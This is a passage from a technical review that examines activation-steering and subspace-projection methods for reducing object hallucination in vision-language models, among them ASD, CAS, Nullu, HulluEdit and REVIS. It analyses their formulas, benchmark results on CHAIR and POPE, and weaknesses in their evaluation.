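*Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built a mean-difference vector from the model's own captions instead of from pairs written by another model. LLaVA-1.5 described 1,000 COCO training images, and a script compared each sentence with the objects that COCO lists. If a sentence mentioned an absent object, every token in it counted as hallucinated. For example, if a photograph shows a dog but no bench, "dog" counts as hallucinated along with "bench" in the sentence "A dog sits beside a bench". The steering vector for each layer points from the average state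 of the hallucinated tokens to the average state of the others.

These labels are also noisy because the paper's rule matches an object's name as a string of letters anywhere in the sentence. Taken literally, it would count "located", a word LLaVA uses often, as a mention of a cat. Matching only whole words would avoid this, but the rule does not require it.

Su and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of token apart, and the best was right 82.5% of the time. They took this as evidence that hallucination has a distinct pattern in the hidden states. But they drew the training and test tokens at random from the same 500 images, so tokens from one sentence could appear in both sets with the same label. A probe could then do well by recognising the sentence. It could also use position, since hallucinated sentences tend to come later.

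Adding the vector directly worked only within a narrow range. On POPE's COCO questions, accuracy peaked about 1.8 points above the baseline at a strength of 0.3. On A-OKVQA and GQA images the gains were smaller, and at 0.5 accuracy fell to about 3 or 3.5 points below the baseline. Activation Steering Decoding (ASD) therefore runs the model twice for each token, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and combines the two scores for each word $w$:

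$$s_w = (1+c)\,s_w^{+} - c\,s_w^{-}.$$

A short calculation shows why this can be gentler than simply using a stronger vector. Suppose that steering by $\alpha$ changes a word's score from $s$ to $s + a\alpha + b\alpha^2$, where $a$ describes the intended effect and $b$ the distortion that grows with strength. With equal strengths in both directions and $c = 1$, the combined score is

$$2(s + a\alpha + b\alpha^2) - (s - a\alpha + b\alpha^2) = s + 3a\alpha + b\alpha^2.$$

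ASD triples the intended effect of a single pass without increasing the distortion. A single pass at three times the strength would give the same intended effect, but with a distortion of $9b\alpha^2$. The approximation holds only for small edits, and it does not show whether the intended direction is the right one. If the vector also shortens captions, ASD triples that effect too.

ASD lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 40.0% and its recall from 82.8% to 82.0%. A vector made from only 100 images worked about as well, with a CHAIR_S of 40.4%. On POPE with greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.0% on COCO, from 79.0% to 85.1% on A-OKVQA and from 76.6% to 83.5% on GQA. The COCO result is the best from a grid of steering strengths that Su and colleagues tested on the same questions, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

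ASD's effect on answers again differed between models. On GQA images, LLaVA-1.5 without steering answered "yes" for more than two fifths of the absent objects. ASD reduced this to about a fifth, but recall fell from nearly 100% to below 90%. Qwen-VL-Chat without steering missed about half of the objects that were present. ASD raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 83.8%, the paper's largest gain with greedy decoding. As with VTI, the model's largest improvement came from missing fewer objects, and the published scores imply that its false positives rose from about 1.5% of absent objects to about 7%.

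The two passes double the computation, but a graphics processor can run them side by side. Running them this way took about 24.7 milliseconds per token instead of 22.1 for a 100-token answer, or 12% longer. A 20-token answer took 19% longer. On a server already busy with other requests, the second pass would add more time. General ability stayed about the same, with LLaVA-1.5's total score on the MME benchmark rising by 17 points and Qwen-VL-Chat's falling by 14.

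### Context-preference steering and the visual-neglect account

VISTA is based on the assumption that a model should rely more on the image. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, tested this assumption with vectors meant to control two preferences separately: one between the image and common knowledge, and one between the image and the prompt. For the first, they generated 51 images that contradict common knowledge, such as one of a blue banana, and asked questions whose answers depend on which source the model follows. For the second, they made 110 examples in which the image and the prompt disagree. One might show an apple while the text mentions an orange, and its counterpart would reverse the two so that a general preference for one of the words doesn't affect the result.

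Instead of sorting these examples into two sets and averaging, they measured how strongly the model preferred the image's answer. Just before the model writes its answer, the preference is the highest score of any token that could begin the image's answer minus the highest score of any token that could begin the other one. If "blue" scores 14 and "yellow" 12, the preference is 2. At each layer, a ridge regression then finds a vector $v$ that predicts this number from the hidden state:

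$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(\text{pref}_i - v\cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The hidden states are the outputs $m^{(\ell)}$ of the small network in each layer. Each has 4,096 entries, far more than there are examples, so many vectors would fit the data, and the penalty $\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$ selects a short one. The regression makes better use of how strong each preference is than a plain average does, but adding a vector that predicts a preference may not change it.

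The method, CAS (context-preference activation steering), adds the two vectors in layers 11 to 14 only, each with its own strength. For captions, it can also steer harder at positions where the model usually hallucinates more. The strengths can be negative, and this is central to the argument. The table shows CHAIR_S in percent when CAS uses only the image-versus-text vector, with positive strengths meant to favour the image:

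| Strength | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra | Qwen-VL | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Degenerate | 68.9 | 21.0 | Degenerate |
| −1 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| 0 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| +1 | 36.6 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| +2 | 18.8 | 44.0 | Degenerate | 50.0 |

Positive strengths reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, but Qwen-VL hallucinates less when the vector favours the text, and InstructBLIP improves in both directions. If the models hallucinated because they neglected the image, positive strengths should have helped all four. The other vector also has an unexpected effect, lowering LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S to 35.4% when steering favours common knowledge over the image.

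This is good evidence that one steering recipe doesn't suit every model. It is weaker evidence against visual neglect as an explanation, because the "towards the image" direction came from short questions with two conflicting answers. The same vector may do something else in a long caption, where there is no conflict to resolve. The sweeps also don't include recall, so the lowest hallucination scores could come from captions that name few objects.

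At the settings that Wu and colleagues selected on separate images, CAS lowered CHAIR_S from 57.6% to 35.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 61.0% to 44.0% for Shikra, from 50.8% to 38.0% for Qwen-VL and from 52.6% to 36.0% for InstructBLIP. F1 did not fall for any of them. With all captions cut to 64 tokens, CHAIR_S still fell substantially for LLaVA-1.5 (43.4% to 30.8%) but only slightly for Qwen-VL (30.4% to 28.4%). On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's Hal fell from 31.1% to 17.2% and its Cover from 49.4% to 46.7%. Its average POPE accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.6%, although its accuracy on the adversarial questions fell from 83.5% to 83.2%.

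CAS took 28.1 milliseconds per token and the unmodified model took 29.7, a difference within the measurement noise. CAS also avoided the repetition that Wu and colleagues observed with PAI, which repeated six-word sequences about 16 times as often as unmodified LLaVA-1.5 did.

At a high strength, CAS caused runaway repetition when it edited layers 1 to 9, and had almost no effect from layer 16 onwards. The weak effect in later layers seems to conflict with *Same Attention, Different Truths*, which found that object words draw on the image mainly in layers 20 to 27. This may be because CAS edits the tokens being written, not the image patches those tokens attend to. Its vectors may also be too short in later layers. If the states there are larger, the regression can predict the same preference with smaller weights, so the same strength has less effect.

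### What else the vector contains

Averaging removes only differences that are unrelated to how the researchers divided the examples. If accurate captions are also longer than false ones, the mean difference contains length as well as accuracy. One can think of it as a sum,

$$v = v_{\text{faithful}} + v_{\text{length}} + v_{\text{topic}} + v_{\text{style}} + \text{noise},$$

and steering multiplies all the terms by the same strength. More examples reduce the noise but leave the other terms in place.

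VTI's published example of a caption pair shows how this can happen. The true caption describes a man sitting on his luggage in about 130 words. The false one has about 80 words, adds a water bottle, and ends with a remark that it is "uncertain" what another man is doing. The captions differ in length and tone as well as accuracy, and VTI takes its hidden states from the last token, where the longer caption is complete. The resulting direction could partly represent that a description is finished. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that VTI does change how the end-of-sequence token competes with other tokens.

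ASD's two sets differ in topic and position because sentences with hallucinations tend to come later and describe the background. One of VISTA's two runs has no image, which in LLaVA-1.5 also moves the last prompt token 576 positions earlier. CAS's reversed pairs cancel a preference for particular words, but its examples are all short questions, which are very different from the captions it steers.

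Even a small unwanted part of the vector can matter. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studied mean-difference vectors in text-only language models and identified directions in which a small change has an unusually large effect on the output. These directions accounted for only 1–5% of the vectors' squared length, but steering along them alone moved behaviour the wrong way on at least 53% of inputs in every condition tested.

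A basic control is to replace the steering vector with a random one of the same length, at the same layers and tokens, and to repeat this with several random vectors. If random vectors lowered CHAIR_S as much as VTI's directions do, the improvement would come from disturbing the model rather than from anything the directions represent. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a control of this kind for text-only models, but the papers on VTI, ASD and CAS don't report one. The CAS paper comes closest, because adding its vector to LLaVA-1.5 lowers CHAIR_S and subtracting the same vector raises it, which is hard to explain as general disturbance.

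Beating a random vector would still not show that a steering vector targets hallucination specifically. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses (the typical cosine is about 1/64), so a vector that only changed caption length could easily beat it. Huang recommends two further checks: matched statements with reversed labels, to rule out effects of sentence form, and paraphrases, to test sensitivity to wording. For captions, researchers could also build a vector from long and short descriptions that are all accurate. If this vector reduced hallucination as much as VTI's textual direction at the same recall, the false objects in VTI's captions would have contributed little to the result.

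## Removing a hallucination subspace

Adding a fixed vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount, including states that need no correction. The alternative is to find the directions in which hallucinated and truthful states differ and delete whatever a state contains along them. Let $B$ be a matrix whose columns are $k$ such directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The edited state is

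$$h' = (I - BB^\top)h,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The numbers $B^\top h$ say how far the state extends along each direction. Multiplying them by $B$ turns them back into a vector, which the formula subtracts. The operation is a projection, and the combinations of the columns of $B$ make up the subspace that it removes.

In a two-dimensional example, the subspace is spanned by the single direction $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the state is (5, 0). The state extends 3 units along $b$, so the projection subtracts $3b$, or (1.8, 2.4), and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The state (4, −3) is already perpendicular to $b$ and doesn't change. Steering with the fixed vector $-3b$ would have the same effect on the first state but would move the second to (2.2, −5.4). Projection adapts the size of the edit to the state and needs no steering strength, although researchers still have to choose $k$ and the layers.

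Projection also sets every state's component along $b$ to zero, which may not be where truthful states lie. If truthful states average 5 along $b$ and hallucinated ones 7, both end up at 0. The edit then removes this difference instead of moving hallucinated states towards truthful ones.

The main risk is that the model also uses the removed directions for correct inference. For example, the direction that separates captions with an invented chair from captions without one may be the one the model uses for chairs in general, so deleting it would make it harder for the model to report real chairs. Huang points out that preserving a property of the edited state, such as its length, does not guarantee that the model will make the same decisions after the remaining layers run. Huang also notes that removing a subspace shared by several tasks can impair all of them. Measuring recall and performance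 on unrelated tasks can reveal such damage.

### Nullu: editing the weights once

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, took their directions from the pairs of true and falsified captions that Zhou and colleagues made for LURE. (REVIS, the single-layer method by Wu and colleagues, draws on the same pairs but projects one steering vector against another.) Nullu has four steps:

1. Run the model on each image with the true caption and again with the false one, and average the hidden states over all tokens.
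2. Subtract the true average from the false one. The differences $e_i$ for all pairs form the rows of a matrix $E$, one matrix per layer.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to $E$. SVD finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length, then the next such direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The top $k$ form $B$.
4. Replace the weights $W$ of the small network in that layer with $(I - BB^\top)W$.

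The new weight matrix has the same size as the old one, so the edited model runs at the same speed. The edit removes less than the formula for $h'$ suggests, because it changes only the small network in layers 16 to 32. The hidden state keeps its components in the subspace after that network, where attention heads can still use them.

As written, the third step ignores which caption in a pair is true. The directions depend only on

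$$E^\top E = \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

and each term stays the same if $e_i$ changes sign. Swapping the true and false captions in any number of pairs would produce the same edited model. Yang and colleagues link Nullu to direct preference optimisation, a method of retraining on preferred and rejected answers, because the first training step in a simplified model contains the same differences $e_i$. But preference training uses the labels to move the model towards the preferred answer, and Nullu can only remove the ways in which the two captions differ. A natural control would be to build $B$ from pairs of captions that are both true, which the paper doesn't report.

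The table gives the results in percent, before and after the edit. Caption recall is the share of objects marked as present in POPE that the model mentions in a longer caption. Nullu's settings for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 include beam search, which follows three candidate captions at once, so the CHAIR_S and caption-recall baselines for these two models also use it. Beam search adds computation at inference, although the edit adds none.

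| Model | CHAIR_S | Caption recall | POPE recall | POPE accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.5 → 15.2 | 64.2 → 63.6 | 89.4 → 87.1 | 78.0 → 79.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.1 → 21.4 | 45.9 → 45.8 | 97.1 → 78.5 | 55.2 → 66.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 → 15.6 | 60.3 → 61.6 | 89.1 → 90.6 | 72.8 → 74.0 |

The caption results are encouraging, because hallucination fell in all three models and recall hardly moved. The POPE results are weaker. Before the edit, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to nearly everything and missed about 40 of 1,500 present objects. After the edit, it missed about 320. Under the usual model of yes/no decisions, in which the answer is "yes" when a normally distributed signal passes a threshold, the unedited MiniGPT-4 could have reached about 65% on the adversarial questions by saying "yes" less readily. LLaVA-1.5 could have reached about 80% in the same way, slightly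 more than it reached with Nullu. Only mPLUG-Owl2 improved on both present and absent objects.

Removing four directions worked best for LLaVA-1.5, lowering CHAIR_S to 15.2%. Removing two left it at 20.2%, and removing eight or sixteen gave 17.8% and 17.2%. If the largest differences between the captions accounted for the hallucination, removing the first two directions should already have helped. Some of this variation may be noise, since each run used 500 images. Yang and colleagues chose four after a sweep on CHAIR, so the 15.2% is probably a little optimistic.

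To see what the removed directions represent, Yang and colleagues scored the vocabulary against them, much as the logit lens does with hidden states. The top words were mostly about position and arrangement: "left", "right", "background", "nearby", "closer", "another". They interpret this as the language prior, noting that similar words become frequent when the model describes distorted images. It could also reflect how the false captions were written, since inserting an object into a description usually takes a phrase such as "in the background". Correct descriptions need these words too, but the edited LLaVA-1.5 did no worse on MME's subtasks for position (104.4 before, 105.6 after) or counting (118.3 before, 121.1 after). Its total for the perception tasks rose from 1,246 to 1,331, and more than half of that gain came from the subtask on reading text.

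Yang and colleagues also checked whether the subspace captures hallucination in new images. They took 100 images on which Nullu had corrected the caption, subtracted the edited model's states from the original model's, and found that these differences overlapped with the subspace about ten times as much as random vectors did. This result was almost certain in advance, because the edit removes components in the subspace and the differences it makes will therefore tend to lie there, whether or not the subspace has anything to do with hallucination.

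### A linguistic bias in the image tokens

Nullu needs pairs of true and false captions. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead derived their directions from ordinary captions and removed them from the image tokens. They argue that training has to bring image and text tokens closer together, because an attention head compares tokens by a dot product, which means little unless they share a coordinate system. But they claim that training goes too far, and that image tokens acquire statistical patterns of language that are unrelated to the particular image and obscure its details. They call this over-alignment.

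To estimate the bias, they collected token embeddings from captions in the pretraining data, computed the mean $m$, and found the principal components $k_1, k_2, \dots$, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The first few components were almost identical across text datasets. They then measured how much of an image token's length, after subtracting $m$, lies in the text subspace. The share was high in the early and middle layers and dropped sharply when they left out the top components. Leaving out components can only lower this share, but the size of the drop shows that the overlap is concentrated in a few of them. It does not show that alignment training caused the overlap. Testing that would require comparing models trained with more and less alignment.

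For an image token $v$, the correction is

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big((v - m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i.$$

The mean makes this formula different from the plain projection. Taking the dot product of both sides with $k_i$ gives $v' \cdot k_i = m \cdot k_i$, so every image token ends up with the average text token's value along each removed direction. This deletes the variation between image tokens in those directions, but setting them to the text average is a strange way to undo excessive alignment with text. If the method works, the likely reason is that the variation was unhelpful.

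Two experiments provide evidence on this. In the first, Saini and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the 80 COCO classes from the image tokens, and the probes did better at every depth after the projection. A projection cannot add information, and a probe on the full states could in principle have ignored the removed directions, so the improvement means that those directions made the objects harder for a probe to learn. It does not show whether they also hinder the model. In the second experiment, they read single patches with the logit lens at layers 26 to 28. The patches decoded to tokens such as "a" and "in" before the projection, and to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" afterwards. However, the examples cover only a few patches, and removing directions that common words share would push those words down the ranking whatever the patch shows.

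A third experiment tests hallucination directly. On images with a dining table but without objects that often accompany one, such as a cup or a bottle, the edit cut the rate at which the model reported the missing objects by more than half on average. Causal-LLaVA had pulled apart the representations of tables and their usual companions by retraining, with little effect on CHAIR, so a larger effect from deleting a few directions is surprising. The benchmark scores compare the projection with VISTA (all figures in percent):

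| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | Recall | AMBER Hal | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unsteered | 52.8 | 77.9 | 38.8 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VISTA | 46.4 | 75.7 | 31.9 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Projection | 45.6 | 75.1 | 29.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Unsteered | 35.2 | 67.1 | 28.6 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VISTA | 33.0 | 60.5 | 25.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Projection | 29.8 | 67.5 | 25.1 | 88.4 |

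On LLaVA-1.5, the projection performed about as well as VISTA but lowered recall by nearly three points, so part of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. The result was better on Qwen2.5-VL, where the projection lowered CHAIR_S by more than five points with no loss of recall. VISTA reduced CHAIR_S by less and lowered recall by almost seven points. Scores on two general benchmarks, MME and MMBench, rose slightly for both models. The paper reports lower Hal on AMBER but gives no Cover scores.

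Saini and colleagues also applied the projection during training. They fine-tuned only the projector, with the top two components removed from its output, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for the same time. On satellite images and on photographs containing text, a language model graded the debiased versions' captions 1.7 to 3.5 points higher out of 100. Because the data and training time were matched, the gain can be attributed to the projection, but it may not come from fewer invented objects, since the grade covers the whole caption. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that a linear subspace may fail to isolate the bias on unfamiliar kinds of data.

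### HulluEdit: three parts of one state

Both methods remove the same directions for every image, which could delete real evidence in some of them. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HulluEdit*, raise this objection to Nullu and compute new subspaces for every token that the model writes. They edit the state $h$ at the last layer, after splitting it into three perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_U + h_P + h_R.$$

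The visual part $h_U$ is the projection of $h$ onto eight directions. These come from an SVD of the image tokens' states at layer 26, with more weight given to tokens that resemble $h$. For the prior part $h_P$, the method collects the states of recent text tokens, removes their components along the eight visual directions, and keeps the top five directions of what is left. The remainder $h_R$ covers the other 4,083 of the state's 4,096 dimensions.

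The method then shrinks two of the parts instead of deleting them:

$$h' = h_U + \frac{h_P}{1+\lambda_n+\lambda_p} + \frac{h_R}{1+\lambda_n}.$$

The strength $\lambda_n$ grows as the visual share of the state's squared length falls, and $\lambda_p$ grows with the prior's share. If the shares are 25% visual, 25% prior and 50% remainder, the published settings for LLaVA-1.5 give a $\lambda_n$ of 1.8 and a $\lambda_p$ of about 0.09, so the prior shrinks to 35% of its length and the remainder to 36%. In a case like this, HulluEdit shrinks everything outside the eight visual directions almost equally.

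Lin and colleagues prove that the edit leaves $h_U$ unchanged because the parts are perpendicular. Their measurements agree. The edit changed states by around 0.001 along the visual directions and around 10 along the prior ones, though perpendicularity all but guarantees the first number. Neither the proof nor the measurement shows that eight directions hold all the visual evidence, or that the other parts hold none. The text states used to derive $h_P$ include those of correctly named objects, and they have absorbed information from the image through attention. $h_U$ also stays unchanged only until the model normalises the state before scoring words. In the example, the edit raises the visual share from 25% to about 73%, and rescaling the state to its old length would make the visual part 1.7 times as long.

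With captions of up to 64 tokens, HulluEdit lowered CHAIR_S from 20.4% to 13.0% for LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 23.6% for MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 13.6% for mPLUG-Owl2. Nullu's CHAIR_S was higher than HulluEdit's for LLaVA-1.5 (15.2%) and lower for MiniGPT-4 (21.4%). But the baseline figures match those in the Nullu paper to the second decimal, which suggests that Lin and colleagues copied them instead of running all the methods side by side. The effect was small on newer models. CHAIR_S fell from 15.6% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.4% to 12.8% for Intern2.5-VL, and recall fell by less than a point in each.

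On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 82.5%. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that its false positive rate fell from about 31% to 23%, while recall rose slightly. Because recall didn't fall, a general shift toward answering "no" can't explain this gain, though it could explain Nullu's gain for the same model.

Other measurements show some drawbacks. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, recall stayed close to the original 54.6% across a range of settings, but on AMBER, Cover fell from 48.9% to 47.0% as Hal fell from 34.3% to 22.4%. On MME, scores for existence, position and colour rose, but the counting score dropped from 118.3 to 105.0. Lin and colleagues suggest that information about number may lie in the remainder. Shrinking this part of the state because nobody has identified what it does risks losing such information. One of their example captions, of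 a motorcycle beside a forest sign, omits the nonexistent backpack mentioned in the original but keeps returning to the sign, with the words "the sign signifies national forest sign".

HulluEdit limits this damage with a gate, which applies the edit only if the visual share is below one threshold or the prior's share is above another. Removing the gate raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 13.0% to 22.9%, which is worse than with no edit at all. Removing only the requirement that the prior directions be perpendicular to the visual ones raised it to 15.9%. The gate therefore contributed more than the geometry that the proofs are about. The paper's list of settings omits both thresholds, and its results don't include the share of tokens edited.

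## REVIS: one purified vector at one layer

Nullu and HulluEdit use projection to remove components from a model's weights or hidden states. REVIS, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies projection to a steering vector instead. It builds a vector meant to represent visual information, subtracts the part that resembles the language prior, and adds the rest at one layer, at tokens with a high risk score. Wu and colleagues assume that the model often has the right visual information but that language priors suppress it in the deeper layers. They acknowledge that REVIS can't help much when the model failed to perceive something.

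### Five kinds of hidden state

REVIS starts from the same pairs of true and falsified captions as Nullu. The model doesn't write these captions. Wu and colleagues feed it the text, with or without the image, and record the hidden state of the last token. This gives five kinds of state:

| State | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| $h_{\text{true}}$ | Yes | True caption |
| $h_{\text{false}}$ | Yes | False caption |
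| $h^{\varnothing}_{\text{true}}$ | No | True caption |
| $h^{\varnothing}_{\text{false}}$ | No | False caption |
| $h^{\varnothing}_{\text{refuse}}$ | No | A refusal, such as "I don't see any image here." |

They plotted these states for 1,000 pairs with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar vectors close together. The true and false captions overlapped in the shallow layers and formed separate groups in deep layers such as layer 27 of Qwen2.5-VL. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model internally distinguishes faithful text from hallucinated text. They chose the last token so that differences in wording would not produce the separation, but that token can attend to the whole caption, so its state may still reflect the caption's length and phrasing.

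The first of the two vectors, the raw visual vector, is the average effect of adding the image to a true caption:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \operatorname{mean}\left(h_{\text{true}} - h^{\varnothing}_{\text{true}}\right).$$

VISTA computes a similar difference separately for each image, while REVIS averages over 100 examples. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one photograph and leaves the general effect of having an image present. The vector therefore can't indicate whether a particular photograph contains a bench. At best, it can make the model rely more on the information it has already extracted from the photograph.

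The second vector represents the language prior:

$$v_{\text{prior}} = \operatorname{mean}\left(h^{\varnothing}_{\text{false}} - h^{\varnothing}_{\text{refuse}}\right).$$

This vector should point from admitting ignorance towards guessing. But the false captions are long descriptions of a scene, and the refusals are short sentences about a missing image, so the vector also reflects differences in length and subject. It may have little to do with falsehood, because a model without the image can't check which caption is true. Replacing the false captions with true ones would be a simple test of this, but the paper doesn't report it. If the vector stayed nearly the same, it would represent describing a scene in general.

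The state closest to an actual hallucination, $h_{\text{false}}$, appears in neither vector, whereas VTI's textual direction depends on it.

### Subtracting the language prior

REVIS then removes from the visual vector whatever lies along the prior vector. This is one step of the Gram-Schmidt process, a standard way of making vectors perpendicular:

$$v_{\perp} = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}} \cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\text{prior}} \rVert^2}\, v_{\text{prior}}.$$

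For example, if $v_{\text{raw}} = (3, 4)$ and $v_{\text{prior}} = (1, 1)$, their dot product is 7 and the squared length of $v_{\text{prior}}$ is 2, so the formula subtracts 3.5 times (1, 1), or (3.5, 3.5). This leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1).

The two starting vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, so the projection shortens the raw vector from 5 to about 0.7. The direction of the result also becomes unreliable, because a small error in the raw vector can reverse it. If the average had been (3.6, 3.4), the projection would have left (0.1, −0.1), which points the opposite way.

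It is unclear how close REVIS comes to this situation. Wu and colleagues say that the two vectors have a high cosine similarity in deep layers, and they treat this as evidence that the raw vector contains the language prior. They cite the t-SNE plots but give no number. Those plots show individual states and don't preserve angles, so they can't show the cosine between two average differences. In an appendix, they write that the nearly parallel case did not arise in their experiments, again without a number.

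Both statements could be true if the cosine similarity is moderate, because a value near zero would mean there is little language prior to remove, and a value near 1 would leave little of the vector for steering. At a cosine of 0.7, projecting out the language prior leaves 71% of the raw vector's length, and at 0.9 it leaves 44%. Reporting one cosine per model would settle the question.

A high cosine wouldn't prove that the raw vector contains a tendency to guess, either, because both vectors may include a general signal that there is an image to describe. The raw vector separates runs with an image from runs without one, and the prior vector separates text that describes an image from text that reports its absence. If they share that signal, the projection would remove part of the visual signal that REVIS is supposed to strengthen.

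### Choosing the layer and opening the gate

To choose a layer, Wu and colleagues ask the model POPE-style questions about 100 COCO training images and sort the hidden states by whether the answer was correct. Each state gets a risk score,

$$R(h) = -\cos(h, v_{\perp}),$$

which is high when the state points away from the purified vector. At a useful layer, wrong answers should have a higher average risk than correct ones. REVIS searches from the last layer backwards and stops at the first layer where they do.

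After the search, the detailed algorithm in the appendix adds a line that picks the layer with the largest gap between the two averages, which can differ from the layer the search found. If the gap were 0.02 at layer 27 and 0.10 at layer 24, the search would stop at 27, but the extra line would pick 24. Anyone repeating the work would have to find out which rule produced the published results.

Because the states are sorted by correctness, the score may also not measure hallucination alone. Wu and colleagues label the states behind wrong answers "hallucinated", but some wrong answers miss an object that is present. Qwen2.5-VL makes this mistake far more often than it invents objects. If the calibration questions produced a similar mix of errors, the layer search mostly measured how well the vector separates correct answers from missed objects at each layer.

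The scores of the correct answers also determine the threshold $\tau$. With the setting for Qwen2.5-VL, 80% of them fall below it, so about one correct calibration answer in five would still trigger the edit. When the model writes, REVIS computes the risk of each new token's state and applies

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v_{\perp} & \text{if } R(h) > \tau, \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

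With the purified vector from the example, (−0.5, 0.5), the state (3, 4) has a risk of about −0.14 and the state (4, 3) a risk of about 0.14. If the threshold is 0.1, REVIS edits only the second state. At a strength of 1.6, it adds (−0.8, 0.8), giving (3.2, 3.8), whose risk is about −0.09. The size of the edit is the same however far the risk exceeds the threshold.

The chosen layers are close to the end of the network: layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the second-to-last in the LLaVA models and the third-to-last in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. An edit there can barely change which image patches the model attends to, because so few attention layers remain. It should act much like a fixed bonus or penalty for each word. The gate makes this bonus or penalty depend on the risk score, but that score measures how much a state resembles an average effect of images, without comparing the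 next word with the image.

### Results on captions

Wu and colleagues tested REVIS on captions for 100 COCO images. The table gives the scores in percent without and with REVIS. The paper doesn't state the token limit for the two InternVL models. For the other models, it was 512.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31 → 25 | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52 → 46 | 11.1 → 9.0 |
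| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45 → 43 | 9.1 → 7.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54 → 30 | 15.8 → 14.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30 → 26 | 7.5 → 6.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29 → 24 | 8.4 → 7.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30 → 23 | 9.1 → 5.7 |

With 100 images, each percentage point of CHAIR_S is one caption, so the main result, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is a difference of six captions. If the two sets of captions came from different images, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −6 to 18 points, which includes zero. Comparing captions of the same images can be more precise, but how much more depends on how many captions REVIS corrected and how many it introduced errors into, which the paper doesn't report. If REVIS corrected six captions and introduced errors into none, a method with no real effect would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected ten and introduced errors into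 four others, the figure would be 18%.

The result for LLaVA-1.5 is much stronger, with a 24-point drop in CHAIR_S. Even the wider kind of interval runs from about 11 to 37 points. CHAIR_S also fell in all seven models, which would be unlikely if REVIS did nothing, although the models were probably tested on the same images. For Qwen3-VL, one of the newest models tested, the difference was only two captions, and there was no difference with a 64-token limit.

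Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that REVIS reduces hallucination by about 19% "compared to state-of-the-art baselines". REVIS lowers CHAIR_S from 31% to 25%, which is a 19% reduction, but 31% is the score of the unsteered model. The best rival in the main table is AGLA, which adjusts the next-word scores using a second view of the image that keeps the parts relevant to the prompt. AGLA scores 29%, so REVIS's reduction against it is about 14%, or four captions in every hundred. An appendix table lists AGLA at 32% under the same conditions. If that figure is correct, the best rival is M3ID, a contrastive method, at 31%, and the 19% claim holds against the rivals too.

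### Fewer faulty captions, the same share of absent objects

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, REVIS reduced the number of faulty captions by about a fifth but barely changed the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. If the captions mention as many objects as before, the remaining faulty captions must contain about 25% more absent objects each, on average. If the number of absent objects per faulty caption stayed the same, the captions must mention about 20% fewer objects overall. Both changes could also have happened to a smaller degree.

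Recall and caption length would help to tell these apart, but the paper reports neither. Both matter especially for steering. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* found that as VTI's strength increased, CHAIR_S fell but captions also became steadily shorter. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) added a vector of fixed strength to LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on AMBER. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 12.0% to 7.4%, but coverage also fell, from 50.3% to 45.4%, and the share of responses with any hallucination fell only from 36.4% to 35.9%.

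One published pair of captions fits the second explanation for REVIS. Unsteered Qwen2.5-VL wrongly describes an adult in a photograph of a ribbon-cutting ceremony as wearing a helmet, while with REVIS it describes only the children as wearing helmets. The REVIS caption is also shorter, at roughly 155 words instead of 210, and omits the table, the pink jacket and the signage. The photograph does contain helmets, so the original mistake was an attribute error, and the example doesn't show REVIS removing a mention of an absent object.

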